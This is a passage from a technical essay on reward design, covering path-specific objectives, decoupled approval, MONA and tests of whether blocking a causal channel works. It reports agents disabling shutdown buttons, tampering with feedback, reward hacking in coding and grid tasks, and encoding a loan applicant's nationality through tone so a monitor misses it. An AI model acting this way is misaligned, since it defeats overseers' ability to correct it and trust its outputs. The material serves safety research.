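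with both rises measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. If the new policy keeps to a fraction 1/n of them, in their original proportions, χ² is n − 1. For a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the guarantee shrinks quickly:

| Share of the base policy's behaviour that the new policy keeps to | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward |
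|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 | +0.80 |
| One third | 2 | +0.20 |
| One fifth | 4 | −0.24 |

The guarantee doesn't apply if the agent does something the base policy never does, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad that behavior could be. This is a serious gap for a designer worried about rerouting, since an agent that reroutes often does something nobody has done before.

### Which model fits which system

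The margin rule suits a system, such as a network that reads X-rays, that has a reliable core cue and can't influence the cases it sorts. The designer can estimate the salience of each shortcut, cover the most salient ones and stop when the core cue outweighs the shortcuts that remain.

Covering proxies only until the core cue outweighs the rest is not enough if the designer wants a protected attribute to have no influence on the result. A misleading watermark does no harm once the core cue outweighs it, but a proxy for race can shift a lender's estimates even if it never decides a case alone. In the opening example with five independent proxies, covering four still leaves 64% of the original gap between the groups, compared with 97% when all five are open. Leaving one proxy open can therefore be acceptable in an X-ray classifier but not in a credit model.

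The theorem on omitted attributes applies best to agents that pursue a fixed objective for a long time and can trade one attribute for another. It mainly assumes that the omitted attributes compete with the rewarded ones for resources. If an attribute uses nothing the agent needs, the agent gains nothing by lowering it, though it might still do so by accident. The work on correlated proxies is more useful when there is an acceptable base policy and the designer can keep the agent close to it, as developers try to do with chatbots. If the system only chooses from a short list of policies, such as twenty pricing rules a lender has already approved, the designer can evaluate each one directly.

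Coverage that is sufficient while a recommender only predicts clicks may be insufficient once it is deployed. When it predicts clicks from an old log, it is a classifier, and its mistakes don't change the log. Once the company uses its predictions to choose posts and retrains it on how people respond, it can affect the opinions and habits recorded in its future data.

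## Removing the incentive with path-specific objectives

Some opinions bring in more clicks than others, even when a designer hides information from the recommender or penalises certain posts. The designer can instead change the objective so that the recommender gets no reward for clicks it gains by changing people's opinions. The hard part is doing this while still rewarding the clicks it gains in other ways.

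### Ignoring the effect through one channel

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, published a formula for maximising a quantity while ignoring the effect through one channel. The original idea was Chris Olah's. Let B be the variable on the ignored channel, such as whether someone presses a shutdown button, and let C be the outcome, with utility U(C). The formula draws two actions, A from a probability distribution d and A′ from a distribution d′:

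v(d′) = E[U(C)], with B drawn from P(B | do(A)) and C drawn from P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

Here "do" marks an intervention. A determines B, and A′ affects the outcome by every other route, so the system can't change B by changing d′. A distribution d is optimal if, when B comes from d, no d′ scores higher than d.

Suppose an AI can make paperclips, and a person presses the shutdown button if it starts work. If nobody presses the button, the AI earns 10 for working and 0 for stopping. If someone does, it earns 0 for working and 10 for stopping. It can also disable the button and then work, which leaves it with one fewer paperclip.

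| Action | Button | Ordinary score | Score under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Disable the button, then work | Not pressed | 9 | 4.5 |
| Stop | Not pressed | 0 | 5 |

An ordinary maximiser disables the button, but under the formula, disabling it only wastes a paperclip. If the AI always worked, the formula would treat the button as pressed, so stopping would score higher. If it always stopped, working would score higher. The only solution is to choose randomly between working and stopping, each half the time, which gives the scores in the last column. With a finite set of actions, a solution always exists, but it may have to be random, as it is here.

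The AI now has no reason to disable the button, but it still doesn't behave sensibly. Its real score is 0 whether it works or stops, because the person presses the button exactly when the AI works.

The formula also prevents the AI from using evidence about B. Suppose someone will press the button if a coin lands heads, and the AI sees the coin. The AI gets a reward of 3 for making a paperclip if the button is pressed and 2 for making a staple if it isn't. Making a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails would get 2.5 on average. But the formula draws B independently of the coin, so the AI always makes a paperclip and gets 1.5 on average.

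*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests a variant that draws B from a fixed distribution over actions, which the AI doesn't optimise. Comments on the note point out two weaknesses. If the fixed distribution consists of random actions that would never lead anyone to press the button, the AI is sure that nobody will press it and never checks. The variant also conditions on B instead of intervening on it, so the AI could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed unless it wins, which makes an unpressed button proof of a win. Taylor's formula avoids this trick because setting the button to "unpressed" by intervention gives no evidence about the lottery.

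### Delicate and robust state

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to systems that act over many steps. It divides the state of the world into a *delicate* part, Z, and a *robust* part, S. The delicate part, which may include people's political beliefs, is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The robust part is everything the designer is willing to let the agent use as a means, such as users' loyalty to a service that recommends well.

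A reward can be hard to specify for several reasons. There may be no acceptable ranking of the possible values, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe one. The law may forbid rewarding some effects, such as moving a market price. A reward can also be unenforceable. If Z is the code that calculates the reward, an agent that alters the code may no longer receive the penalty for doing so.

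In the original causal graph, each action affects both parts of the next state, the robust state S and the delicate state Z, and each part can affect the other later. The *cut graph* removes the arrows from the agent's actions and from S to later values of Z. If only the arrows from actions were cut, the agent could still change Z by first changing S. After both cuts, no directed path leads from the action to Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

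The agent's actions still affect Z in the real world, so the designer has to calculate what the score would be if they didn't. This requires a *default action*, ā, for comparison. Apart from a constant, the *path-specific objective* for an action a is

U(a, Z_ā),

the utility that results when the agent takes action a but the delicate state takes the values it would have had after ā. The calculation also assumes a policy for the agent's later actions.

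In the earlier recommender example, a political post earned 0.30 clicks from existing interests and 0.25 from changed opinions, and the total of 0.55 beat the apolitical post's 0.50. If the apolitical post is the default, the objective scores both posts as if opinions had not changed. The political post then scores only 0.30, so the recommender shows the apolitical one.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give three ways to estimate what the delicate state would have been:

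- A *policy baseline* simulates a trustworthy default policy and takes the delicate state from the simulation. This is the most principled choice, but it needs a good model of the whole system.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself.
- A *fixed state* keeps the delicate state at its current value, which is reasonable if the designer can record that value and expects little change.

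The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If the designer used the delicate state that the agent's behaviour produces, the calculation would yield the ordinary objective, which still has the incentive the designer is trying to remove.

### The barging example

The same paper illustrates the objective with a small example, in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is slow and earns little reward. The short route is fast, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into the river.

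| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Earns 1 and ends | Earns 1 and ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Earns 10 and ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, earns 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so its objective is calculated as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent does. Under that assumption barging doesn't open the short way, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. A penalty of 11 for barging would also work here, since it would lower the standard agent's total to −1. The path-specific objective is for cases where nobody can write such a penalty.

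The agent still responds to where the person actually is. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested an agent that took a random action 10% of the time and so sometimes barged by mistake. It earned 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for barging. The same indifference means the agent has no reason to prevent an accident or help the person out of the river.

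The result depends on which variables the model contains. Suppose we add a variable that isn't in the paper's model, "path is clear", and the short way earns 10 whenever it is true. Barging changes this variable directly, through an arrow that doesn't pass through the person's position, but the designer has marked only the position as delicate.

| How the model represents a clear path | What the objective holds fixed | Barge, then short way | Long way | Agent's choice |
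|---|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on the person's position | Position | 0 | 1 | Long way |
| Barging changes it directly | Position | 10 | 1 | Barge |
| Barging changes it directly | Position and "path is clear" | 0 | 1 | Long way |

In the second row, the agent barges again for 10, and the real person ends up in the river. The calculation treats the person as still standing on the path even though the path is clear, and nothing in the model rules this out. The agent has no control incentive on the person's position, as the theorem guarantees, but it does have one on "path is clear", which carries the same information.

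Kenton and colleagues advise that no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another, and following that advice would catch this mistake. The mistake may be harder to avoid when a system learns its own model. If one sensor tracks people and another detects obstacles, barging always changes both readings, so data from barging alone don't show whether one change causes the other.

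### No incentive, but still an influence

An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective is guaranteed to have no instrumental control incentive on the cut variable in the designer's graph. The agent may still influence that variable, even systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. The objective therefore differs from methods meant to keep part of the world unchanged.

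For the result to be safe, the delicate state also has to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet. They also give the example of software that prevents accidental deletion of a project by making users type "Delete" and the project's name. Path-specific objectives suit systems like these, which withstand accidents but not deliberate attempts.

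Their recommender experiment shows what happens without stability. They used an existing simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which a population of neural networks learned to predict each user's clicks. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst, which favoured networks that had made users' tastes more predictable.

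The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, and changed the score used to choose which networks to copy. In the fixed-state version, they calculated the score as if preferences had stayed at their starting values. For the policy baseline, they used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

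Across 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more drift because they showed the same topics more often.

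The experiment also included an earlier method, *context swapping*, which regularly moves each network to a different group of users so that it doesn't benefit from the changes it caused. At first this slowed learning, which also slowed the drift in users' preferences. Later it made the networks more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more.

A designer can show that a state is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that harms it, but proving stability is much harder. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think assuming stability may be reasonable for isolated systems, such as the code of a reward function, and for political preferences that already withstand pressure from many sides. They also say the assumption could fail if the content that most interests a user happens to radicalise them, because a recommender could then radicalise them without any incentive to do so. A related objection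 is that an agent can systematically influence a delicate variable that shares information with its utility, even without an incentive.

### What experiments can't measure

To calculate a path-specific objective, the designer has to know how an action would affect the score along some paths but not others. Experiments often can't reveal this, even with unlimited data. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when they can. If the random factors behind different variables are independent, experiments fail to determine the effect of X on Y along the chosen paths if and only if there is a variable W, other than X, with

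- an open path from X to W,
- an open path from W to Y, and
- a blocked path from W to Y.

The 2022 paper restates this condition with a stray "no" that reverses its meaning, so the 2005 version is the one to use.

Avin and colleagues call W a *recanting witness* because it has to behave in two ways at once. One of their examples is AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. The direct effect of pneumonia on survival then depends on the pneumonia a patient has with AZT, but the antibiotics depend on the pneumonia the same patient would have without it. No experiment can put one patient in both conditions. The same question can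 be answered for painkillers taken for headaches, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

The problem also arises for recommenders. Suppose a post affects users' mood, and mood affects clicks both directly and through opinions, which the designer treats as delicate. Experiments show that two thirds of users are in a good mood without the post and one third with it. Two different populations, adapted from Avin and colleagues' proof, fit these results equally well:

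| Type of user | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good mood with or without the post | 0 | 1/3 |
| Good mood only without the post | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Good mood only with the post | 1/3 | 0 |
| Bad mood either way | 0 | 1/3 |

Suppose a good mood leads to a favourable opinion, and users click only if they have both. The post's path-specific score combines each user's mood after seeing the post with the opinion they would have had without it. Only users who would be in a good mood both with and without the post count as clicking, so the score is 0 in the first population and 1/3 in the second. If another post scored 0.2, the designer couldn't tell which of the two posts the recommender should show.

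In the general cut graph, the robust state is often a recanting witness, because it affects both later rewards and the delicate state. This problem doesn't arise for effects that span a single time step, or in linear models, where the average effects along each path add up. A simulator also solves it, because the designer can run the same simulated user twice with the same random events, once with the post and once without.

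Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, develop another approach, which splits the treatment into separate components. A recommender's designer could use it if, say, a post's subject affected opinions and its headline affected clicks. The designer could then measure the effect of the headline alone by pairing the subject of one post with the headline of another. The approach doesn't help when the same feature of a post affects both opinions and clicks.

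As long as the value used for the delicate state doesn't depend on the agent's action, the agent has no incentive to change that state, even if the value is a poor estimate, because changing it gains the agent nothing in the calculation. The error can still make the agent choose worse actions, some of which may harm the delicate state by accident.

### Earlier proposals as special cases

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that several earlier safety proposals also replace the real delicate state with one that the agent can't affect. *Frozen preference models* use a fixed state. For example, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function also uses a fixed state, and in that case the delicate state is the reward function.

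*Counterfactual reward functions* use a policy baseline to score agents whose reward function people update over time. Such agents have a reason to interfere with the updates. Suppose an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly counts rocks. Visiting its user would correct the mistake, but the agent can also alter the function so that both rocks and diamonds count. This proposal scores the agent with the reward function that would have existed if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as visiting the user, so the agent gains nothing by altering the real function.

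*Decoupled approval* protects feedback from tampering when agents learn from a supervisor's approval of their actions (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*). At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only the rating. In the path-specific scheme, this is a policy baseline with the agent's own policy as the default. Taylor's formula uses two draws in the same way.

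Suppose an agent can work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button that corrupts the feedback, which the supervisor rates 0. If the button adds 10 to every rating, an ordinary agent gets 10 for pressing it and 1 for working. With decoupled approval, an agent that currently does each half the time receives these average ratings:

| Action the agent asks about | True rating | Button adds 10 to every rating | Button adds 10 only to ratings of pressing it |
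|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Press the button | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the third column, tampering raises both averages equally, so training still favours work. Uesato and colleagues prove that whenever tampering adds the same amount to every rating, training pushes the policy in the same direction, on average, as it would with honest feedback. The proof holds even if the ratings don't take tampering into account, so the supervisor doesn't have to recognise it.

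The assumption fails in the last column. If pressing the button also persuades the supervisor that pressing it is good, training favours pressing it unless the agent presses it less than a tenth of the time. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption don't meet their assumption. In their 3D simulation, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while decoupled ones avoided it and still did the task well. But one version that learned the value of each action went back to tampering when the researchers left out a correction for how often it asked about each action.

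These proposals all need the part they protect to be stable, a requirement that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say earlier work had not acknowledged.

### Removing the incentive to plan ahead

The methods so far require the designer to name the delicate variables. *MONA* does not, because it rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, which removes the incentive to control any later state.

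An agent trained this way can learn a long plan only if the overseer can see the value of each step. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the two tasks that used language models, they gave both methods the same feedback at each step.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automated judge checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. MONA's agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, high-quality ones.

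The second task is a clear case of rerouting through a proxy. A model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

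MONA's agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the monitor almost never penalised it. It described the finances of one Welsh teacher, whom the biased data favoured, as sound. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it warned that the same income and expenses left very little to spare. In another test, swapping nationalities sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score but left MONA's unaffected.

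The penalty hardly mattered. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it used tone instead. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it was more likely to discover the indirect method.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from data released with the original study. The ordinary agent hacked the task in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked it in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that always hacked, and it unlearned the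 hack. Because that agent had already discovered the hack, this is good evidence that MONA changed the incentive.

Even when MONA works as designed, it doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that only lists the expected test answers. An agent can also take the first step of a longer hack by chance if that step looks good by itself. And MONA may miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant.

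### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA's protection also depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues changed the loan task so that a separate model, which didn't change during training, read each summary and made a decision, and the result became the approval score. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, which led the other model to base its decisions on nationality. Training still rewarded only one step at a time, but that reward now depended on the later outcome.

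They describe a range of ways to give approval. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task and approves only actions that would help. This is restrictive, so they expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful an action would be to the agent, without seeing what happens next. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality might forecast a high reward without mentioning that the agent was cheating. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases approval on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

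A practical system would probably need to learn approval from examples. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox by training one model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to a hack. The approval score was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

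Heath's runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most used a single random seed. Longer training might make the agent more capable, or it might bring the hacking back. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

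## When an unblocked variable stands in for the blocked one in the agent's predictions

A path-specific objective scores an action as if one variable had kept its old value. The agent may never see that happen, so it has to predict the score from data in which the variable did change. Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that users' original opinions would have produced, but they warned that removing an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. In 2021, the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman gave an example in which manipulation continues even though the designer cuts the causal graph as intended.

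### Two swords

An agent in a mobile game picks each new player's opponent and is scored on how much the player then spends on items. It can choose a highly skilled opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the defeat on not having that weapon, and buys it.

Let R be the player's ranking of the items after the match. To stop the agent from manipulating R, the designer replaces it with the original ranking. The score becomes the predicted spending of a player who has met this opponent but still ranks the items as before.

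Suppose the shop sells a plain longsword for $5 and a flashy sword for $20, and new players know the two are equally good. The agent can choose between two equally skilled opponents, one with each sword. Players who lose to the longsword still believe the swords are equally good and buy the cheaper one. Players who lose to the flashy sword start to overrate it and buy it, so an ordinary agent picks that opponent.

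With the original ranking restored, the predicted player buys the longsword after either match, and both opponents score $5. The agent no longer gains by changing the ranking, though it could still pick the flashy opponent because the scores are tied. The match also affects K, the player's knowledge of how to play, but both opponents teach the player that swords are useful.

### A sword and a mace

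Now suppose the flashy weapon is a mace, as good as the longsword but used differently. Players who lose to a mace start learning to use one, so K changes whenever R does.

| Opponent's weapon | Ranking, R | Knowledge, K | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Original | Swords | $5 |
| Mace | Overrates the mace | Maces | $20 |
| Mace, with the original ranking put back | Original | Maces | Never observed |

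The new objective depends on the last row. A model that attributes the extra $15 to the ranking predicts $5 there, and a model that attributes it to knowledge predicts $20. Both fit the data perfectly. If the agent learns the knowledge model, it uses K as a proxy for R, so it picks the mace opponent just as it did before the fix, and real players still overrate the mace.

Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, or a violation of positivity, meaning that the data contain no examples of the counterfactual case. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, because every new player falls into one of the first two rows.

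Many models between these two also fit. Let R and K each equal 1 if the match changed that variable and 0 if it didn't, and let predicted spending be 5 + aR + bK. The data determine only the sum a + b = 15. The objective sets R to 0, so the mace opponent scores 5 + b, and the agent chooses that opponent whenever b is positive. If the fitting method breaks ties by choosing the smallest sum of squared weights, a and b are both 7.5, and the mace opponent scores $12.50 against $5. The fix then halves the gain from manipulation but doesn't change the agent's choice.

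### Weaker correlations

In real data, R and K would not always vary together. If spending depended only on the ranking and the agent could observe the ranking exactly, enough data would show that K has no effect. But Farquhar and colleagues point out in their work on path-specific objectives that beliefs are hard to observe.

Suppose half of all players overrate the mace. A survey and K each match a player's ranking 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the survey shows the original ranking but the player has learned the mace, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the best prediction is $12.50. If the player has learned the sword instead, it is $5.18. An agent that puts the original ranking in place of the survey answer therefore still expects more money from players who have learned the mace. A larger sample wouldn't change this, because K contains information about the ranking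 that the survey misses.

Armstrong and Gorman argue informally that the values of K that typically follow a manipulative action will also tend to accompany high spending. Holding R fixed may weaken that correlation, but they see no general reason to expect it to disappear.

When the missing combination does occur, it may come from unusual people. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks. The artist doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are, so the match leaves the ranking unchanged. An agent could end up choosing opponents for everyone based on what artists do.

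It is hard to predict how an agent will behave when its objective assumes something so unlikely. *JFK was not assassinated* describes an agent that gives zero probability to Kennedy's assassination. If it had been in charge of his security in Dallas, it would have sent the Secret Service agents home. Yet an agent that believes something impossible may not always behave very differently from one that doesn't.

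### Side effect or purpose

Tom Everitt and Ryan Carey, who helped develop the theory of control incentives, accepted that an agent can influence a variable as a side effect even without a control incentive on it. They agreed that this is especially likely when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They defended the control incentive as a description of the agent's instrumental goals, and renamed it "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish those goals from side effects.

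Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect. He said that when two variables share information, the agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected one, so the fix doesn't work as intended.

Later work on intention helps separate the two positions. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention, unlike a control incentive, concerns why an agent chose its policy. One definition in Carey's thesis takes a policy the agent rejected and gives some variables the values they would have had under the chosen policy. If the rejected policy then scores at least as well as the chosen one, and no smaller set of variables would be enough, the agent intended to influence those variables. The test uses the agent's own beliefs about the world.

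Under the knowledge model, the agent rejected the longsword opponent, which would also score $20 if players learned the mace anyway. By this definition, the agent intended to change K, and the change in R is a side effect. The definition gives the same answer for an agent with the same beliefs and the original objective, so it can't show whether the fix protected the player's ranking.

Carey's *impact incentive* separates the two cases. It exists if every optimal policy moves a variable further than some threshold from where a baseline policy would leave it. The baseline here is choosing the longsword opponent. With two swords, the fix makes both opponents optimal, and one of them leaves the ranking unchanged, so there is no impact incentive on R. With the mace and the knowledge model, the only optimal choice changes the ranking, so there is an impact incentive. This supports Armstrong's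 complaint that the fix failed, even if the agent did not manipulate R on purpose.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest studying such cases by measuring the mutual information between the protected variable and the utility. If the agent tries each opponent half the time, the player's actual ranking carries 1 bit of information about the new score under the knowledge model and none under the ranking model. Their recommender simulation is weaker evidence for Armstrong and Gorman's objection, because users' preferences in the simulation would drift even if the agent predicted perfectly.

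The same limit applies to MONA. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states, but their proof doesn't rule out systematic influence on those states.

### Cutting more variables

Koen Holtman, who had developed similar counterfactual designs for agents that take many actions, objected that Armstrong and Gorman's graph had no direct arrow from the choice of opponent to spending. This implies that the choice affects spending only through R and K. But an opponent who was sure to win and steal all the player's possessions would also raise spending, because the player would have to replace them. Holtman would include that arrow, along with one from K to R to explain why the two change together.

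In Holtman's graph, replacing R closes one route but leaves others open, so he prefers to say that the method suppresses an incentive rather than removes it. He thinks that replacing K as well would partly solve the problem of unlikely counterfactuals. But each additional replacement weakens the agent's ability to raise spending, and Holtman notes that picking opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result.

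Suppose the regression also has a third weight, for the direct effect of meeting the mace opponent. All three effects occur together, so the data determine only the sum of their weights, which is 15. The same tie-breaking rule then makes each weight 5.

| What the objective holds fixed | Score of mace opponent | Score of longsword opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 | $5 |
| Ranking | $15 | $5 |
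| Ranking and knowledge | $10 | $5 |
| Ranking, knowledge and the direct effect | $5 | $5 |

The agent keeps choosing the mace opponent until the last row, where it has no reason to prefer either.

Holtman also gives an example in which the original fix works. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Users click posts about cats half the time. They click a first post about pandas 40% of the time, but after clicking it they like pandas so much that they click every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get 0.97. If the objective leaves out the change of opinion, the panda posts score 0.66, and the agent shows cats.

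He adds that the fix can't protect opinions if every available post changes them. The agent also needs a good model of each user's original opinions. In practice it would have to build that model from many users' clicks, which makes it hard to separate opinions before a post from opinions after it.

### Data that break the correlation

Carey and colleagues had suggested two ways to keep changed opinions out of the predictions. The designer could assume that posts don't affect one another, or train the prediction model on data from users who each saw only one post. In the panda example, one-post data would show the 40% click rate but not the later 100% rate. A model trained on longer sequences could use earlier panda clicks as a proxy for the changed opinion, just as K stood in for R.

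Holtman thinks the independence assumption is false in practice but that the one-post method would work. However, that method leaves much less training data, which could make recommendations much worse, whether the company cares about profit or user satisfaction.

Showing each player one match wouldn't solve the mace problem, because even a single match changes both R and K before the player buys anything. The designer needs players who learn the mace without overrating it, and could get them by giving randomly chosen players a mace lesson that doesn't involve losing to a superior opponent.

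If spending has a standard deviation of $7.50, about 225 such players are enough to estimate the average to within $1 with 95% confidence. If one player in a thousand had the combination naturally, the designer would need records of about 225,000 players to find that many, and many of those 225 might be artists. The lesson also must not change ordinary players' rankings. Discarding everyone whose ranking changed would again select unusual people.

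The experiment might also show that knowing how to use a mace does make people buy one. The agent would then have an accurate reason to choose the mace opponent, and players' rankings would still change. Better data wouldn't settle whether to protect K too, so the designer would have to decide.

Assumptions can replace some experiments. Carey notes that Carroll and colleagues' work on preference shifts gives conditions under which a designer can use gradual changes in behaviour over long sequences to infer what users would click if their opinions had stayed the same. The resulting objective is only as reliable as those assumptions about how opinions change.

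Another option is an *impact measure*, a penalty on how far the protected variable moves from a baseline. In the mace game, a penalty of more than $15 for changing the ranking would make the longsword opponent the better choice. Carey points out that one version, which compares the distribution of rankings under two policies, needs only ordinary experiments. This version avoids predicting the unobserved row. But the penalty gives the agent a new incentive to control the ranking by keeping it near the baseline, and it discourages changes that players might welcome.

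### Events the agent can't influence

Armstrong's earlier proposals avoid the correlation by basing the counterfactual on an event that the agent's choices can't affect. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call an event *unriggable* if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

In one example, a robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later works at the bar. Half the customers are adults, and a customer's appearance suggests the right age group two thirds of the time. The robot can ask for identification, but loses 1 point each time. Humans check 1% of the customers it doesn't ask, correct any mistakes and deduct 1 point for each. At the bar, the robot earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Giving a wristband to a customer who looks too young earns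 0.99 points on average, and withholding it earns 0, so the robot gives one to everybody.

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two repairs:

- The bar reward can depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. That depends only on age, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. The designer needs a suitable default policy and a good model of what it would have led to.
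- The bar reward can count only customers whom humans check at random, with a gain for serving adults and a loss for serving minors. This keeps the reward tied to real human decisions, but 99% of customers no longer contribute to it if the robot never asks for identification.

With either repair, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. However, the proofs assume that the robot knows the true model of the world, and the failure in the mace game comes from an error in the agent's model.

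A random future event, such as a coin flip, is safer to block. Armstrong and Gorman argue that nothing the agent does now carries information about the flip, so no present variable can act as a proxy for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that if the agent's reward is constant whenever the coin lands heads, it behaves as if the coin will always land tails, so it doesn't need a false belief about the coin. Armstrong and Gorman are less sure about counterfactuals over the agent's own policy, because these may not be independent of the other variables.

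This works for a random check or a shutdown signal that the agent can't influence, but a player's opinion after a match isn't random, and it depends on the agent's choice. A designer could still create the missing data by showing a random 1% of players a fair comparison of the weapons after the match and counting only those players' purchases towards the agent's score. If the comparison restored the original ranking and only the ranking affected spending, these players would spend $5 after meeting either opponent, which would refute the knowledge model. But the agent would learn nothing from the other 99% of sales, and it would gain from any opponent who left an impression that the comparison failed to correct.

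## Testing a block, and what to do when it fails

In the mace game, the designer removed the player's changed ranking from the agent's score, as the causal graph required, yet real players still came to overrate the mace. Checking that the block was in place would not have revealed the problem. A useful test must measure whether the block changed the result the designer cares about. It has five steps: choose a measure of the final effect, compare the effect with and without the block, strengthen the optimizer and measure again, search for routes that are still open, and stop according to a rule chosen before the first measurement.

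### Measuring the final effect

The final effect is whatever the designer built the block to prevent, such as a change in users' opinions or a difference in interest rates between equally creditworthy people of different races. The blocked channel is usually easier to measure, for example by counting how often a monitor catches a forbidden word. But once an optimizer has switched to another route, that count can fall while the effect stays the same. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes a training run in which an accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning made it mention shortcuts less often, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

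A check on the channel can also be too narrow. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a study of coding agents, deleted all later versions of each project, checked whether any remained, and cancelled 12 runs that failed this check. It then examined 386 records of agents' work and found five more leaks, which the check had missed because it covered only later versions. In each, an agent had read an earlier version that changed one of the same files as the fix.

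Designers who control the whole environment can make the effect easier to measure. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants loopholes in text-based games, so that a program can determine with certainty whether an agent used one. This method does not measure cheating by other means.

For prices, the designer can put the protected attribute back into the model and see what changes. New York's financial regulator requires insurers to show that the characteristics they use don't act as proxies in a way that leads to unfair or unlawful discrimination. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes to check this by comparing each characteristic's effect on the price before and after adding the attribute. In the earlier car insurance example, builders paid £250 extra when the insurer ignored gender but only £50 extra when it included gender, so £200 of the surcharge came from occupation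 acting as a proxy for gender. A recovery audit would show only that occupation could act as a proxy.

### Comparing runs with and without the block

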